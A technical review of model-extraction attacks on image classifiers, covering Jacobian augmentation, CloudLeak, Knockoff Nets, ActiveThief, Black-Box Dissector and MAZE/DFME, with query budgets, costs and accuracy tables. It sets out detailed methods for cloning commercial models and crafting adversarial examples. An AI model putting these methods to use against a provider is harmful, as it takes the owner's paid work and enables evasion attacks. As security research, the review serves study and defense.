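S_(ρ+1) = { x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[O(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ } ∪ S_ρ

For two pixels with values 0.40 and 0.70 and derivatives of +0.8 and −0.3, a step of λ = 0.1 gives 0.50 and 0.60. Every input produces one new input, so the set doubles each round, and n seeds become n · 2^ρ inputs after ρ rounds. Each round, only the new inputs need labels, so the total number of queries equals the size of the final set.

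The plus sign is surprising in a method meant to trace the boundary. To a first approximation, the step raises the clone's score for the assigned class by λ times the sum of the absolute derivatives, or 0.11 in the example. If the clone agrees with the victim about x, the new input tends to lie deeper inside the class. It lies nearer the clone's boundary mainly when the two disagree. Papernot and colleagues describe the aim more loosely, as adding data in directions in which the model's output varies.

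They also found that reversing the sign of λ every few rounds raised the clone's agreement with a locally trained digit classifier from 78.01% to 89.28% after nine rounds. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels outside their permitted range, and clipping them back removes the effect of the step. Reversing may also help because a reversed step lowers the score of the assigned class, which moves the input toward the boundary.

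### A modest clone was enough

Papernot and colleagues wanted adversarial examples that would fool the victim, so they did not need a clone that could replace it. Their main victim was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a service that trained models automatically and returned only labels. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to train the classifier, which reached 94.97% accuracy. They then built two clones, one starting from 150 MNIST test pictures and the other from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad.

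| Round | Inputs from MNIST seeds | Clone accuracy | Inputs from hand-drawn seeds | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 1 | 300 | 41.37% | 200 | 19.89% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 74.86% | 800 | 36.87% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 5 | 4,800 | 79.18% | 3,200 | 56.95% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

Both final clones classify digits poorly. The researchers used them to alter 10,000 test digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel's brightness by an amount ε in the direction that increases the clone's loss. With ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the victim misclassified 84.24% of the digits altered with the more accurate clone. The other clone was 14 percentage points less accurate, but the victim still misclassified 78.72% of the digits altered with it.

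The results for a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes were similar. The least accurate of three clones, at 60.12%, produced adversarial examples that fooled the victim about as often as, or more often than, those from clones with 71.42% accuracy. To change the victim's answer, an attacker needs a direction in which the victim's score for the current class falls, and a clone can supply this direction even if it mislabels many inputs. Papernot and colleagues found that their clones' gradients correlated with the victim's.

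The doubling soon requires a large number of queries. The larger traffic-sign seed sets had 1,000 pictures, so by the rule above six rounds bring the total to 64,000 queries, more than the 35,000 pictures used to train the victim. To limit this growth, the researchers altered only a fixed number of randomly chosen inputs in each later round. Over ten rounds from 100 seeds, this reduced the total from 102,400 queries to 3,600. Combined with the alternating sign, this selection gave 82.90% agreement after nine rounds, still better than the original method.

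They also attacked digit classifiers they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services, discarding the probabilities that Amazon returned. With only 800 queries and a logistic regression clone, they produced adversarial examples that Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the time and Google's model 88.94% of the time. Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression, which is particularly easy to fool.

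An owner can make a modest clone much less useful for attacks by training the victim on adversarial examples. When Papernot and colleagues trained a victim on examples with ε = 0.3, only 1.31% of the clone's examples at ε = 0.3 fooled it. Training on smaller perturbations gave much weaker protection. A victim trained with ε = 0.15 misclassified 71.25% of the clone's examples at ε = 0.4.

### CloudLeak

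An accuracy of 81% on handwritten digits is too low for a thief who wants to use the clone in place of the victim. In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tried to match the accuracy of the commercial image services they copied. They started with a network already trained on public photographs and used new pictures in each round instead of altering the same seeds further.

In each round, the attacker takes a random batch of pictures from the victim's field, such as traffic signs, and alters each one until the current clone misclassifies it. The attacker then sends the altered pictures to the victim and trains the clone on the outputs, adjusting only its last few layers. The next round uses the improved clone.

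The active-learning part is a rule for choosing among candidate queries x′:

x* = argmin κ(x′, y, w)

Here y is the predicted label, w is a model's weights, and κ is that model's confidence in y. Yu and colleagues define w as the victim's weights, which their attacker cannot see. But their algorithm uses the clone to make the altered pictures, so in practice the rule has to select pictures on which the *clone* has low confidence.

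They tested several existing ways of altering pictures and added their own, FeatureFool. It takes a source picture x_s and a guide picture x_t from another class and looks for an x′ that minimises

d(x′, x_s) + λ · max( D(φ(x′), φ(x_t)) − D(φ(x′), φ(x_s)) + M, 0 )

The function φ gives the values in one of the network's hidden layers. The first term keeps the new picture close to the source. The second is zero only when the new picture's hidden-layer values are closer to the guide's than to the source's by at least M. M therefore controls how far the picture moves towards the other class.

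Yu and colleagues trained the two Microsoft victim models themselves, while the Clarifai and Face++ models were the providers' own. Each cell in the table below gives the number of queries, then the clone's accuracy with random pictures and with FeatureFool.

| Victim and its accuracy | Small budget | Middle budget | Large budget | Cost of large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs, 77.93% | 430: 10.21% / 15.96% | 1,290: 45.30% / 66.91% | 2,150: 70.03% / 76.05% | $2.15 |
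| Microsoft, flowers, 90.69% | 510: 26.27% / 31.86% | 1,530: 64.02% / 72.35% | 2,550: 79.22% / 88.14% | $7.65 |
| Clarifai, offensive images, 92.10% | 500: 65.10% / 76.20% | 1,000: 72.30% / 87.10% | 1,500: 76.10% / 91.60% | $1.80 |
| Face++, emotions, 72.10% | 680: 26.10% / 44.00% | 1,360: 43.14% / 65.33% | 2,000: 58.10% / 70.76% | $1.00 |

They also copied a face-recognition model on IBM's service. With 3,320 queries the clone reached 83.73% accuracy, compared with the victim's 84.94%.

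These clones are accurate and cost only a few dollars, but they don't show that labels alone are enough to copy a classifier. Yu and colleagues allow the victim to return either labels or confidence scores, and all the services they attacked offered scores. Much of the clone's ability also comes from its pre-training. AlexNet, the simplest pre-trained network they tried, gave the least accurate clones, and a network pre-trained on faces did best against the emotion classifier.

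The accuracies also don't determine how often a clone agrees with its victim. The traffic-sign clone could give the same label as its victim on about 54% to 98% of the test pictures.

### Searching on the victim and on the clone

Binary search on the victim takes about ten queries to find each boundary point, so an attacker with 2,150 queries can find about 215 points. That is enough to copy a linear classifier with up to 215 features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so copying even a completely flat boundary would take about 1.5 million queries.

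The points found in this way are also poor training data for a network. The midpoint between two photographs is a blend of both, and the last few queries of a search are almost identical blends. Yu and colleagues compared line search with FeatureFool on the traffic-sign service, using the same pre-trained network. After 2,150 queries, the clone's accuracy was 15.97% with line search and 74.25% with FeatureFool. Line search reached only 25.17% after 5,000 queries, which they attribute to the similarity of its inputs. Training on 2,150 random traffic-sign pictures had given 70.03%, so an attacker training a network would do much better to send ten ordinary pictures than to use ten queries to find one boundary point.

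An attacker still needs precise boundary points to recover the victim's actual weights, but following the boundary from one point to the next is difficult. Ito and colleagues note that the attacker can only estimate the boundary's direction, and that errors in the estimate can look like the real bends the attack depends on. If the attacker takes very small steps, reaching a bend requires a huge number of queries.

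An attacker who uses the clone to alter inputs needs to query the victim only once per input, to get the label for training. In one dimension, this can be equivalent to binary search. Suppose the attacker knows that 0.1 is negative and 0.9 is positive, and the clone always places its threshold halfway between the nearest opposite labels, so it starts at 0.5. If the victim's threshold is 0.22, a query at 0.5 returns "positive" and the clone's threshold moves to 0.3. A query at 0.3 also returns "positive" and moves it to 0.2.

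With many input features, the clone has an advantage over separate line searches, because training on one answer changes its boundary in other places too. But the queries gather around the clone's boundary even when it is far from the victim's. If the attacker in the example had sent 100 queries between 0.49 and 0.51 before retraining, all would have returned "positive", and the lowest one alone would have revealed as much as all 100. Frequent retraining reduces this waste, and it takes computing time but no queries.

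The CloudLeak results are consistent with this weakness. For all four victims in the table, FeatureFool's lead over random pictures was smaller at the lowest budget than at the middle one. On traffic signs, it rose from about six percentage points to 22. The smaller early lead could be explained if queries chosen using early clones were in the wrong places, although clones trained on so few answers were inaccurate whatever the method.

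### Boundary queries against random ones

Yu and colleagues write that the advantage of adversarial queries shrinks as the number of queries grows. Between the middle and large budgets, FeatureFool's lead fell to about six percentage points for the traffic-sign classifier and 13 for the emotion classifier, but it grew slightly for the other two victims. The size of the lead is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues used the same dataset to train flower classifiers on Microsoft's and Google's services. With 2,550 queries, clones made with FeatureFool reached 88.14% accuracy against both models, while clones made with random pictures reached 79.22% against Microsoft's and 60.10% against Google's.

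Jacobian-based augmentation did less well in their tests. It reached 81.76% on the Microsoft flower classifier with 2,550 queries, only about 2.5 points more than random pictures, possibly because repeated alterations stop producing new information. *PRADA* (2018), a paper on detecting model stealing, describes a variant in which the altered inputs move closer to the clone's boundary each round until they begin to overlap. In the MetaMind experiment, the clone with MNIST seeds similarly gained less than one percentage point in accuracy between rounds four and six, although its labelled inputs increased from 2,400 to 9,600.

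Choosing only the most uncertain inputs can also narrow coverage. Uncertainty is greatest where all the classes meet, so the search can neglect the long stretches of boundary between pairs of classes. Pei and colleagues therefore add a second term that spreads out their generated inputs.

Inputs near the boundary may also be unlike any the clone will receive in use. Large alterations to inputs can "pollute" the training set, as Yu and colleagues put it, and make the clone less accurate. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on simpler models, real examples tended to lie far from the boundary, so a more precise boundary may change few of the clone's answers on ordinary inputs. The precision matters more to an attacker who wants the clone to agree with the original model on difficult cases.

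Recent papers differ on how attackers are likely to choose their queries. *CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prove ownership of graph neural networks, which classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. The researchers expect clones to inherit the victim's behaviour near its decision boundary because attackers typically query there. *Examining the Threat Landscape* describes random selection as simple but effective and uses it for most of its experiments on image classifiers. If attackers choose at random, an ownership test that depends on boundary behaviour could be less reliable.

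Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, ran a much larger label-only comparison. They combined three clone designs, three sources of pictures, five budgets from 1,000 to 45,000 queries and four ways of choosing queries: random selection, active learning, adversarial augmentation, and active learning with augmentation. They ran the resulting 180 attacks against each of three CIFAR-10 victims. The main findings they list concern the victim and the data rather than the choice of queries. Clones reproduced the victim's correct answers much better than its mistakes, so more accurate victims were easier to copy closely. Attacks were more effective when the attacker's pictures were more complex than the victim's training data, and generally less effective when they were simpler.

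## Queries drawn from public images

An attacker can also send unaltered photographs from a public collection and train the clone on the labels the victim returns. Millions of photographs are free to download. Most have nothing to do with the victim's task, but a classifier assigns one of its classes to every input, so a bird classifier will label a picture of a teapot as a species of bird.

When the victim labels a picture of a green teapot "hummingbird", the label doesn't describe the teapot, but it does give the attacker information about the victim. If a green bottle and a green beetle get the same label, the clone learns to associate that shade of green with hummingbirds, which helps it classify pictures of real hummingbirds later. The attacker needs many queries like these because each label reveals so little.

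### Three million photographs

*Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018) copied a classifier using 3,420,662 public photographs, nearly 3.3 million from ImageNet and the rest from COCO. The researchers discarded the existing labels and used the victim model to relabel the images, without scores. The victim and the clone were both VGG-16, a standard convolutional network.

They first copied three classifiers they had trained themselves. One sorted faces into seven expressions, another sorted small pictures into nine kinds of object, and the last decided whether a satellite image showed a pedestrian crossing. For each task, they also trained two models on a separate set of relevant pictures, one using the true labels, which requires no victim, and the other using the victim's labels.

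| Model | Expressions | Objects | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 88.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Relevant pictures, true labels | 82.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% |
| Relevant pictures, victim's labels | 83.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| Public photographs, victim's labels | 83.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Public photographs, then relevant pictures, victim's labels | 87.4% | 94.0% | 95.1% |

The table gives accuracy on test pictures, with every class weighted equally. With public photographs, the clone scored within about a point of the victim on objects and crossings. The object result is less surprising because ImageNet, which Correia-Silva and colleagues treat as unrelated to the task, contains many photographs of dogs, birds and ships, which are among the nine classes. On facial expressions, the clone scored almost six points below the victim and only half a point above the model that did not use the victim.

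They also copied an emotion-recognition service on Microsoft's Azure. Labelling all the photographs took almost four days and cost $342.07. The clone reached 34.1% accuracy on their test faces and the service 35.1%, which they count as 97.3% of the original performance. The clone was about as accurate as the service, but it may not have given the same answers. Both models misclassified about two-thirds of the faces, so they could have agreed on anywhere from 0% to 99% of them.

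### Learning which categories to send

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) used at most 60,000 queries. The attacker doesn't know what the victim's classes mean and sees them only as numbered outputs. In the main experiments, the victim returned a full probability vector for each query.

Their simpler strategy draws photographs at random, which risks wasting queries, for instance by sending thousands of dogs to a bird classifier. The *adaptive* strategy uses reinforcement learning to find out which kinds of picture are worth sending. It needs a category for each photograph in the attacker's collection, such as ImageNet's 1,000 labels, though these don't have to match the victim's classes. Each category z has a number H(z), and a softmax over these numbers gives the probability π(z) of drawing that category. The attacker draws one, sends some of its pictures, computes a reward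 r from the answers and compares it with the recent average reward r̄. The update for the chosen category is

H(z) ← H(z) + α(r − r̄)(1 − π(z))

where α sets the size of the step. In the standard version of this algorithm, the number for every other category z′ moves the opposite way, by α(r − r̄)π(z′). Suppose the categories are birds, dogs and furniture, all equally likely at first, and α is 1. A batch of birds earns a reward of 0.8 when the average is 0.5. The number for birds rises by 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 and the other two fall by 0.1, so the probability of drawing birds next time goes from 33% to 40%. With many categories, the attacker arranges them in a tree and makes one such draw at each level.

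Orekondy and colleagues tried three rewards. The certainty reward is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities, on the theory that high confidence means the image resembles the victim's training data. The diversity reward favours classes that have not come up recently, and the loss reward favours images on which the clone's prediction is far from the victim's. An attacker who sees only labels can still compute the diversity and loss rewards, but the certainty reward becomes useless because the gap between the two highest entries of a one-hot vector is always 1.

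These are the results with 60,000 ImageNet photographs and full probability vectors:

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Its classes also found in ImageNet | Clone, random | Clone, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 42% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 1% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 15% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 0% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

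The adaptive strategy made the clone of the eye-disease classifier three points worse, although Orekondy and colleagues describe its benefit as consistent. It saved far more queries when they mixed the victim's own training pictures into a pool of 2.2 million. For the bird classifier, the adaptive attack then needed 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random selection reached with 60,000. Few attackers, however, have the victim's training pictures in their pool. Certainty was also the best reward in these experiments, so an attacker who sees only labels would lose the signal that produced the largest reductions in queries.

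With labels alone, the clone of the classifier for 256 kinds of object reached 76% to 84% of the accuracy it had with full vectors at every query budget. Applied to the 75.4% in the table, that would be an accuracy of 57% to 63%.

### Active sampling from a pool

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, designed an attack that needs neither scores nor categories for the attacker's photographs. They used *pool-based* active learning, in which the learner chooses from a fixed stock of real examples and invents none. The attack runs as follows:

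1. The attacker sends a random first batch, a tenth of the budget, and records the labels.
2. The attacker trains a clone from scratch on all the answers so far.
3. The attacker runs the clone on every picture in the pool that the victim has not yet labelled. This costs no queries, and the clone supplies a full probability vector for each picture.
4. The attacker uses these vectors, or the clone itself, to choose the next batch, sends it to the victim and returns to step 2.

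Most of their experiments used ten rounds. They compared several rules for the choice in step 4.

Uncertainty sampling picks the pictures for which the clone's output vector has the highest entropy, −(q₁ log q₁ + … + q_K log q_K). If the clone outputs (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for one picture and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for another, the entropies are 0.94 and 0.39 using natural logarithms, so the attacker sends the first. However, this rule can fill a batch with near-duplicates that the clone is uncertain about for the same reason.

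The *k-centre* rule spreads the batch out. The attacker treats the clone's vectors for the labelled pictures as centres and takes the remaining picture whose vector is farthest from its nearest centre. That picture's vector becomes a centre too, and the attacker repeats the search until the batch is full. Suppose the only labelled picture has the vector (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and the candidates are B at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), C at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and D at (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Their squared distances from the labelled picture are 0.065, 1.205 and 1.085, so the attacker takes C. D was almost as far away, but its squared distance from C is only 0.02, so the attacker takes B next.

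In adversarial selection, the attacker chooses the pictures closest to the clone's decision boundary. DeepFool estimates this distance by finding a small alteration that would make the clone change its answer. For a linear clone with the boundary 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 = 0, the point (1, 0) is 0.2 away and (0, 0) is 0.4 away, so (1, 0) is queried first. For a network, DeepFool replaces the boundary with a flat approximation, takes a step and repeats. The attacker sends the original photograph as the query and uses the altered version only to measure distance, unlike in attacks that send adversarial examples.

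Pal and colleagues also combined the last two rules. They first used adversarial selection to shortlist a number of images equal to the total query budget, then used the k-centre rule to pick a varied batch from that shortlist.

The pool held 120,000 small ImageNet photographs. The victims in the table below return only labels. In cells with two figures, the first is agreement on the victim's test pictures with random selection, and the second is agreement with the combined rule.

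| Victim | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries | 30,000 queries | Whole pool | 100,000 noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 91.64% / 95.40% | 95.90% / 97.65% | 97.36% / 98.18% | 98.54% | 20.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.75% / 61.52% | 71.38% / 73.47% | 76.82% / 78.36% | 84.99% | 10.62% |
| Traffic signs | 67.72% / 70.79% | 79.49% / 84.29% | 83.84% / 86.71% | 93.68% | 45.53% |

Careful selection helped most on traffic signs, where 20,000 chosen pictures did slightly better than 30,000 random ones. On CIFAR-10 it saved fewer than 5,000 of 25,000 queries, and with a budget of 10,000, random selection beat three of the four other rules. Pal and colleagues write that querying 30% of the pool gives agreement comparable to querying all of it. That holds for digits, but the best clones of the other two victims were about seven points below the whole-pool result.

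Even these modest gains may partly be due to chance. Pal and colleagues report 84.99% agreement in one place and 81.57% in another for what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 experiment, with the same network design and the whole pool. If two runs can differ by more than three points, a selection rule's 1.5-point gain is hard to tell from random variation.

The source of the images mattered much more. When the queries were noise, the victim almost never returned some of its labels, so the clone could not learn those classes. Pal and colleagues also drew queries from CIFAR-10, which worked consistently worse than the more varied ImageNet photographs.

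### Erasing what the clone relies on

The selection rules above get a single label from each photograph. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) presents an attack designed to get two. In one of its examples, a victim trained on bird species gives an ImageNet photograph a probability of 0.1364 for Anna's hummingbird and 0.1165 for the common yellowthroat. Different parts of the picture account for the two probabilities, but a label-only attacker learns only about the hummingbird. If the attacker could cover the part that looks like a hummingbird, the victim might label the photograph a yellowthroat instead.

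The attacker can't see which part of the picture the victim relies on, so the attack uses the clone as a guide. A method called Grad-CAM produces a rough map of the areas behind a given class score. A convolutional layer computes several grids of values, A₁, A₂ and so on, with each position in a grid corresponding to an area of the picture. Grad-CAM gives grid k a weight α_k, the average derivative of the score with respect to the values in that grid, and computes

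map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

The attacker then works through these steps for the photographs that the victim has already labelled:

1. Compute the map for the clone's top class.
2. Choose a point at random, with a higher chance where the map has higher values, and fill a rectangle around it with random colours.
3. Repeat step 2 several times and keep the version for which the clone gives the victim's original label the lowest probability.
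4. From the versions kept for all the photographs, send the victim those on which the clone is most confident of its new top class, up to the limit for that round.
5. Train the clone on the original photographs and the erased ones together.

If the victim's label changes after part of the photograph is erased, the attacker learns which other class the photograph resembles. An unchanged label suggests that the clone was relying on the wrong area, and training on both versions pushes it towards the areas that remain. The clone may have been only partly wrong, though, because the victim could have recognised the hummingbird from several areas. Each erased picture also uses a query that could have gone to a new photograph.

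The second part of the attack needs no queries. A clone trained on a limited number of hard labels for unrelated pictures tends to overfit, fitting its training pictures too closely and doing worse on new ones. To counter this, the attacker takes photographs that the victim has never labelled, makes several versions of each with random rectangles erased, and averages the clone's outputs across the versions. If three versions give (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The next clone trains on this average as a soft label, alongside the victim's hard labels. This step, a form of self-distillation, adds no new information about the victim, but it trains the clone to give consistent outputs when part of a picture is missing.

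The researchers compared their attack with those of Orekondy and colleagues and Pal and colleagues on four victims that returned only labels, using the same budgets of 100 to 30,000 queries. The query pool was ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. The attack improved accuracy over the best earlier method by at most 8.27%. Across the four victims, the clones reached between 43.04% and 90.57% accuracy, and between 47.60% and 91.37% agreement. Since the least accurate victim scored 77.10%, the least accurate clone was at least 34 percentage points behind its original. Erasing recovers some of the information that scores would have provided, but on hard tasks a label-only attacker with 30,000 queries still got a poor copy.

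### Is the victim only a cheap labeller?

Shafran and colleagues argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) that the attacker's own data may explain most of a model-stealing attack's success. An attacker who already has good pictures for the task could pay people to label them and train a decent model, so the victim model provides little beyond cheap labels. They therefore dispute the claim, usual in papers on model stealing, that the attacker avoids the cost of collecting data as well as labelling it.

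Correia-Silva and colleagues trained one model on relevant pictures with true labels, without using the victim. It reached 93% of the victim's accuracy on expressions, 86% on objects and 97% on crossings. The best clone was better by 4.9, 11.9 and 2.3 points. For crossings, anyone with labelled satellite images could therefore have come close to the clone's accuracy without querying the victim. In Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, too, the clone was only 1.3 points better than a network trained on the pictures' own labels.

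But on the same relevant pictures, the victim's labels gave a more accurate clone than the true labels in all three tasks, by 0.9, 7.9 and 2.1 points. A mere labeller could not have improved on the true labels. Correia-Silva and colleagues conclude that copying the victim's answers, mistakes included, can be more useful than having correct labels. The way they enlarged the picture sets may also have contributed. They cropped, blurred and distorted the pictures, and each altered picture kept its old true label even if the crop had cut out most of the object, while the victim labelled what was left.

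The criticism fits least well when the attacker's images have no correct label, because people could not be paid to label them instead. Pal and colleagues sent ImageNet photographs to a digit classifier, saw only its labels, and trained a clone that agreed with it on 98.18% of real digits. The clone's knowledge of digits must have come from the victim. The eye-disease classifier in *Knockoff Nets* is a harder case. No ImageNet class matches a grade of eye disease, and the test set is split evenly among five grades, so guessing would score 20%. The clone trained on randomly selected images scored 47.7%. Its margin over guessing was 73% of the victim's, although it learned from full probability vectors rather than labels alone.

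Adaptive selection of queries produced its largest savings when the victim's training pictures were in the pool, and otherwise added a few points at most. This fits the CIFAR-10 comparison by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber and agrees with Shafran and colleagues that the attacker's data drives success. However, good data seems to include varied pictures as well as relevant ones. ImageNet photographs worked as queries for copying digit classifiers. CIFAR-10 pictures, which cover only ten classes, made a poor pool for Pal and colleagues, and Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Stealix* that they also made poor queries for copying a classifier of satellite images.

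Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber's clones copied the victim's correct answers more reliably than its mistakes, and any other good classifier would give those correct answers too. Two models that are each right about 91% of pictures must agree on at least 82% of them, even if neither has queried the other. High agreement with an accurate victim is therefore weak evidence of copying unless the researchers also report how often an independently trained model agrees with the victim.

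Some recent experiments give the attacker the data that Shafran and colleagues warn about. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), which examines how many different models can fit the same task about equally well, uses 60% of each data set to train the victim, 20% for the attacker and 20% for testing. One of its two attacks is Knockoff Nets with the loss reward. This design is reasonable for comparing models, but the results can't show what an outsider could achieve, because the attacker's queries come from the same source as the victim's training data. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on watermarks, comes closer to an outsider's position. It simulates theft by training the copy on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, even when the victim classifies clothing.

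Taking labels from a model can save an attacker money. Azure charged Correia-Silva and colleagues a hundredth of a cent per picture, or $342 in total. Human labellers at one cent per picture would have cost about $34,000. An owner loses less if the attacker takes only labels than if the attacker also avoids gathering data, but the attacker still benefits from labelling work that the owner paid for.

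### Pre-trained backbones

The attacker's starting weights also contribute to these results. Orekondy and colleagues started both the victim and the clone from networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Correia-Silva and colleagues did the same for objects and crossings, but for expressions they started every model from a face-recognition network. The victim and the clone therefore have the same *backbone*, the layers that turn a picture into a list of features before a final layer chooses the class. When the attacker then uses ImageNet photographs as queries, the clone's backbone has already been trained on many of them with their true labels.

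If the owner left the public backbone unchanged and trained only the final layer, the attacker could compute the victim's features without a query and would have to copy only a linear classifier. In ResNet-34, the network in *Knockoff Nets*, the backbone has about 21 million weights and produces 512 features for each picture. A final layer for 200 bird species has only 200 × 512 weights and 200 constants, or 102,600 numbers. Owners usually adjust the backbone as well, which makes the real task harder, but the clone still begins close to the victim.

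In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli and colleagues re-examined Knockoff Nets with an attacker who builds the clone on a public pre-trained network and receives full probability vectors. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), they found that the attack worked well even when the clone and victim had different designs, provided both were pre-trained. This condition is an important restriction on the original claim that an attacker needs to know almost nothing about the victim.

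Pre-training isn't always necessary. Pal and colleagues trained small clones from scratch in every round and still copied the digit classifier closely from its labels. But digits are easy to classify, and the team's clones of the CIFAR-10 classifier agreed with it on only 78% of pictures after 30,000 queries. A clone of a classifier for 200 bird species would need to learn far more from each label.

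Many owners now start from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data for others to adapt. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Raj and colleagues, which found that victims adapted from such models are significantly easier to steal than conventional convolutional networks. The proposed reason is again shared features, since the attacker can download the same kind of model. Accuracy could explain part of the difference, because foundation models often make better classifiers, and more accurate victims are easier to copy closely. To avoid the problem, an owner would have to train from scratch, which is rarely practical with a small data set, such as the roughly 6,000 pictures used to train the bird classifier that Orekondy and colleagues copied.

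## Synthetic queries and estimated gradients

An attacker with no suitable images can query the victim with synthetic ones. Random noise is easy to produce, but how well it works depends on the victim. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) used it in *Data-Free Model Extraction* to copy a classifier of house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and the clone was over 84% accurate. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) tried it in *MAZE* on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the clone was only 10% accurate, no better than guessing.

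Both teams therefore trained a generator during the attack to make more useful queries. Their attacks, MAZE and DFME, use the victim's full probability vector in a way that doesn't work when the victim returns only labels.

### Training a generator on disagreement

The attacker feeds random numbers z to the generator G, sends the resulting picture G(z) to the victim V and also runs it through the clone C. A loss L measures how far apart the two outputs are. The attacker trains the clone to reduce this loss and the generator to increase it:

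min_C max_G E_z [ L( V(G(z)), C(G(z)) ) ]

E_z is the average over random z. This is the *disagreement objective*, and training with it resembles training a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator competes with a second network trained to distinguish its pictures from real ones. The generator's target changes during training here, unlike the fixed collection of pictures that a GAN learns to imitate. Once the clone has learned the victim's answers in one region, pictures from that region no longer produce much loss, and training pushes the generator towards other regions.

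In each round, both teams update the generator once and then the clone five times on fresh pictures. Kariyappa and colleagues also retrain the clone on stored pictures and answers, because it can otherwise forget what it learned from pictures that the generator no longer makes. This retraining needs no new queries, and it improved accuracy by 7.3% on average.

Kariyappa and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's and the clone's probability vectors as their loss. Truong and colleagues found that its gradient shrinks as the clone approaches the victim, which leaves the generator with little to learn from. They instead summed the absolute differences between the two models' logits, because the slope of an absolute difference does not depend on its size. With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, the change raised the clone's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1%.

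The attacker can work back from the victim's probabilities to the logits. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, so subtracting the average logarithm removes the constant. For the wolf photograph with probabilities (0.62, 0.35, 0.03), this gives (1.20, 0.63, −1.83). The original logits were 3.03, 2.46 and 0, each 1.83 higher. In the networks that Truong and colleagues tested, the true logits averaged almost exactly zero, so the recovered values matched them. The calculation fails for a one-hot vector because zero has no logarithm.

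### Estimating a slope from probes

Updating the clone requires only the clone's own gradient. To update the generator, the attacker has to know how changes in its weights θ_G would change the loss. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

∂L/∂θ_G = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂θ_G

The attacker owns the generator and can compute the second factor exactly. The first describes how the loss changes with the picture x, and it depends on the victim's hidden weights. MAZE and DFME use *zeroth-order gradient estimation*, which estimates slopes from the values of a function alone. The attacker queries the picture, then queries it again after a tiny step in a random direction, and divides the change in loss by the length of the step. With m random directions u₁ to u_m, each of length one, the estimate is

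g = (1/m) · Σ d · [ L(x + εu_i) − L(x) ] / ε · u_i

Here ε is the step size, 0.001 in both attacks, and d is the number of values in the picture, 3,072 for CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 colour pictures. The factor d is needed because a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient.

Suppose a picture has two values, the true gradient is (0, 0.5), and the random direction is (0.6, 0.8). A step of 0.001 in that direction raises the loss by 0.0004, so the slope is 0.4 and the estimate is 2 × 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.48, 0.64). This is far from the true gradient, but the errors cancel when estimates from many random directions are averaged. Estimating the gradient for the picture takes far fewer queries than estimating it for the generator's weights, which typically number in the millions.

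### What a generator step costs

Each picture in a generator step requires m + 1 queries, one for the picture and one for each of its m probes. Kariyappa and colleagues used batches of 128 pictures with ten probes each, so a generator step used 128 × 11 = 1,408 queries. The five clone updates in each round used another 640. More than two-thirds of the queries therefore went into improving the generator, and the budget of 30 million queries allowed about 14,600 rounds. At $0.0001 per query, the attack would cost $3,000.

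Truong and colleagues estimated the gradient from a single random direction. In 3,072 dimensions, such a direction typically lies about 89 degrees from the true gradient, so the estimate is a very poor approximation. But it always points towards higher loss, because the direction is reversed when the measured change in loss is negative. When the team flipped the sign of that change at random half the time, the clone's accuracy never passed 20%. Reaching 85% took about 10 million queries with one or three directions, and 20 million with ten. Kariyappa and colleagues, however, found that using fewer than ten directions made the clone less accurate on CIFAR-10.

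Kariyappa and colleagues compared MAZE with noise and with Knockoff Nets, which sends public pictures:

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Noise | Public pictures | MAZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 91.04% | 37.59% | 47.26% | 82.90% |
| SVHN house numbers | 95.25% | 77.68% | 92.77% | 94.32% |
| Traffic signs | 97.43% | 18.61% | 89.86% | 88.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 10.00% | 82.56% | 89.85% |

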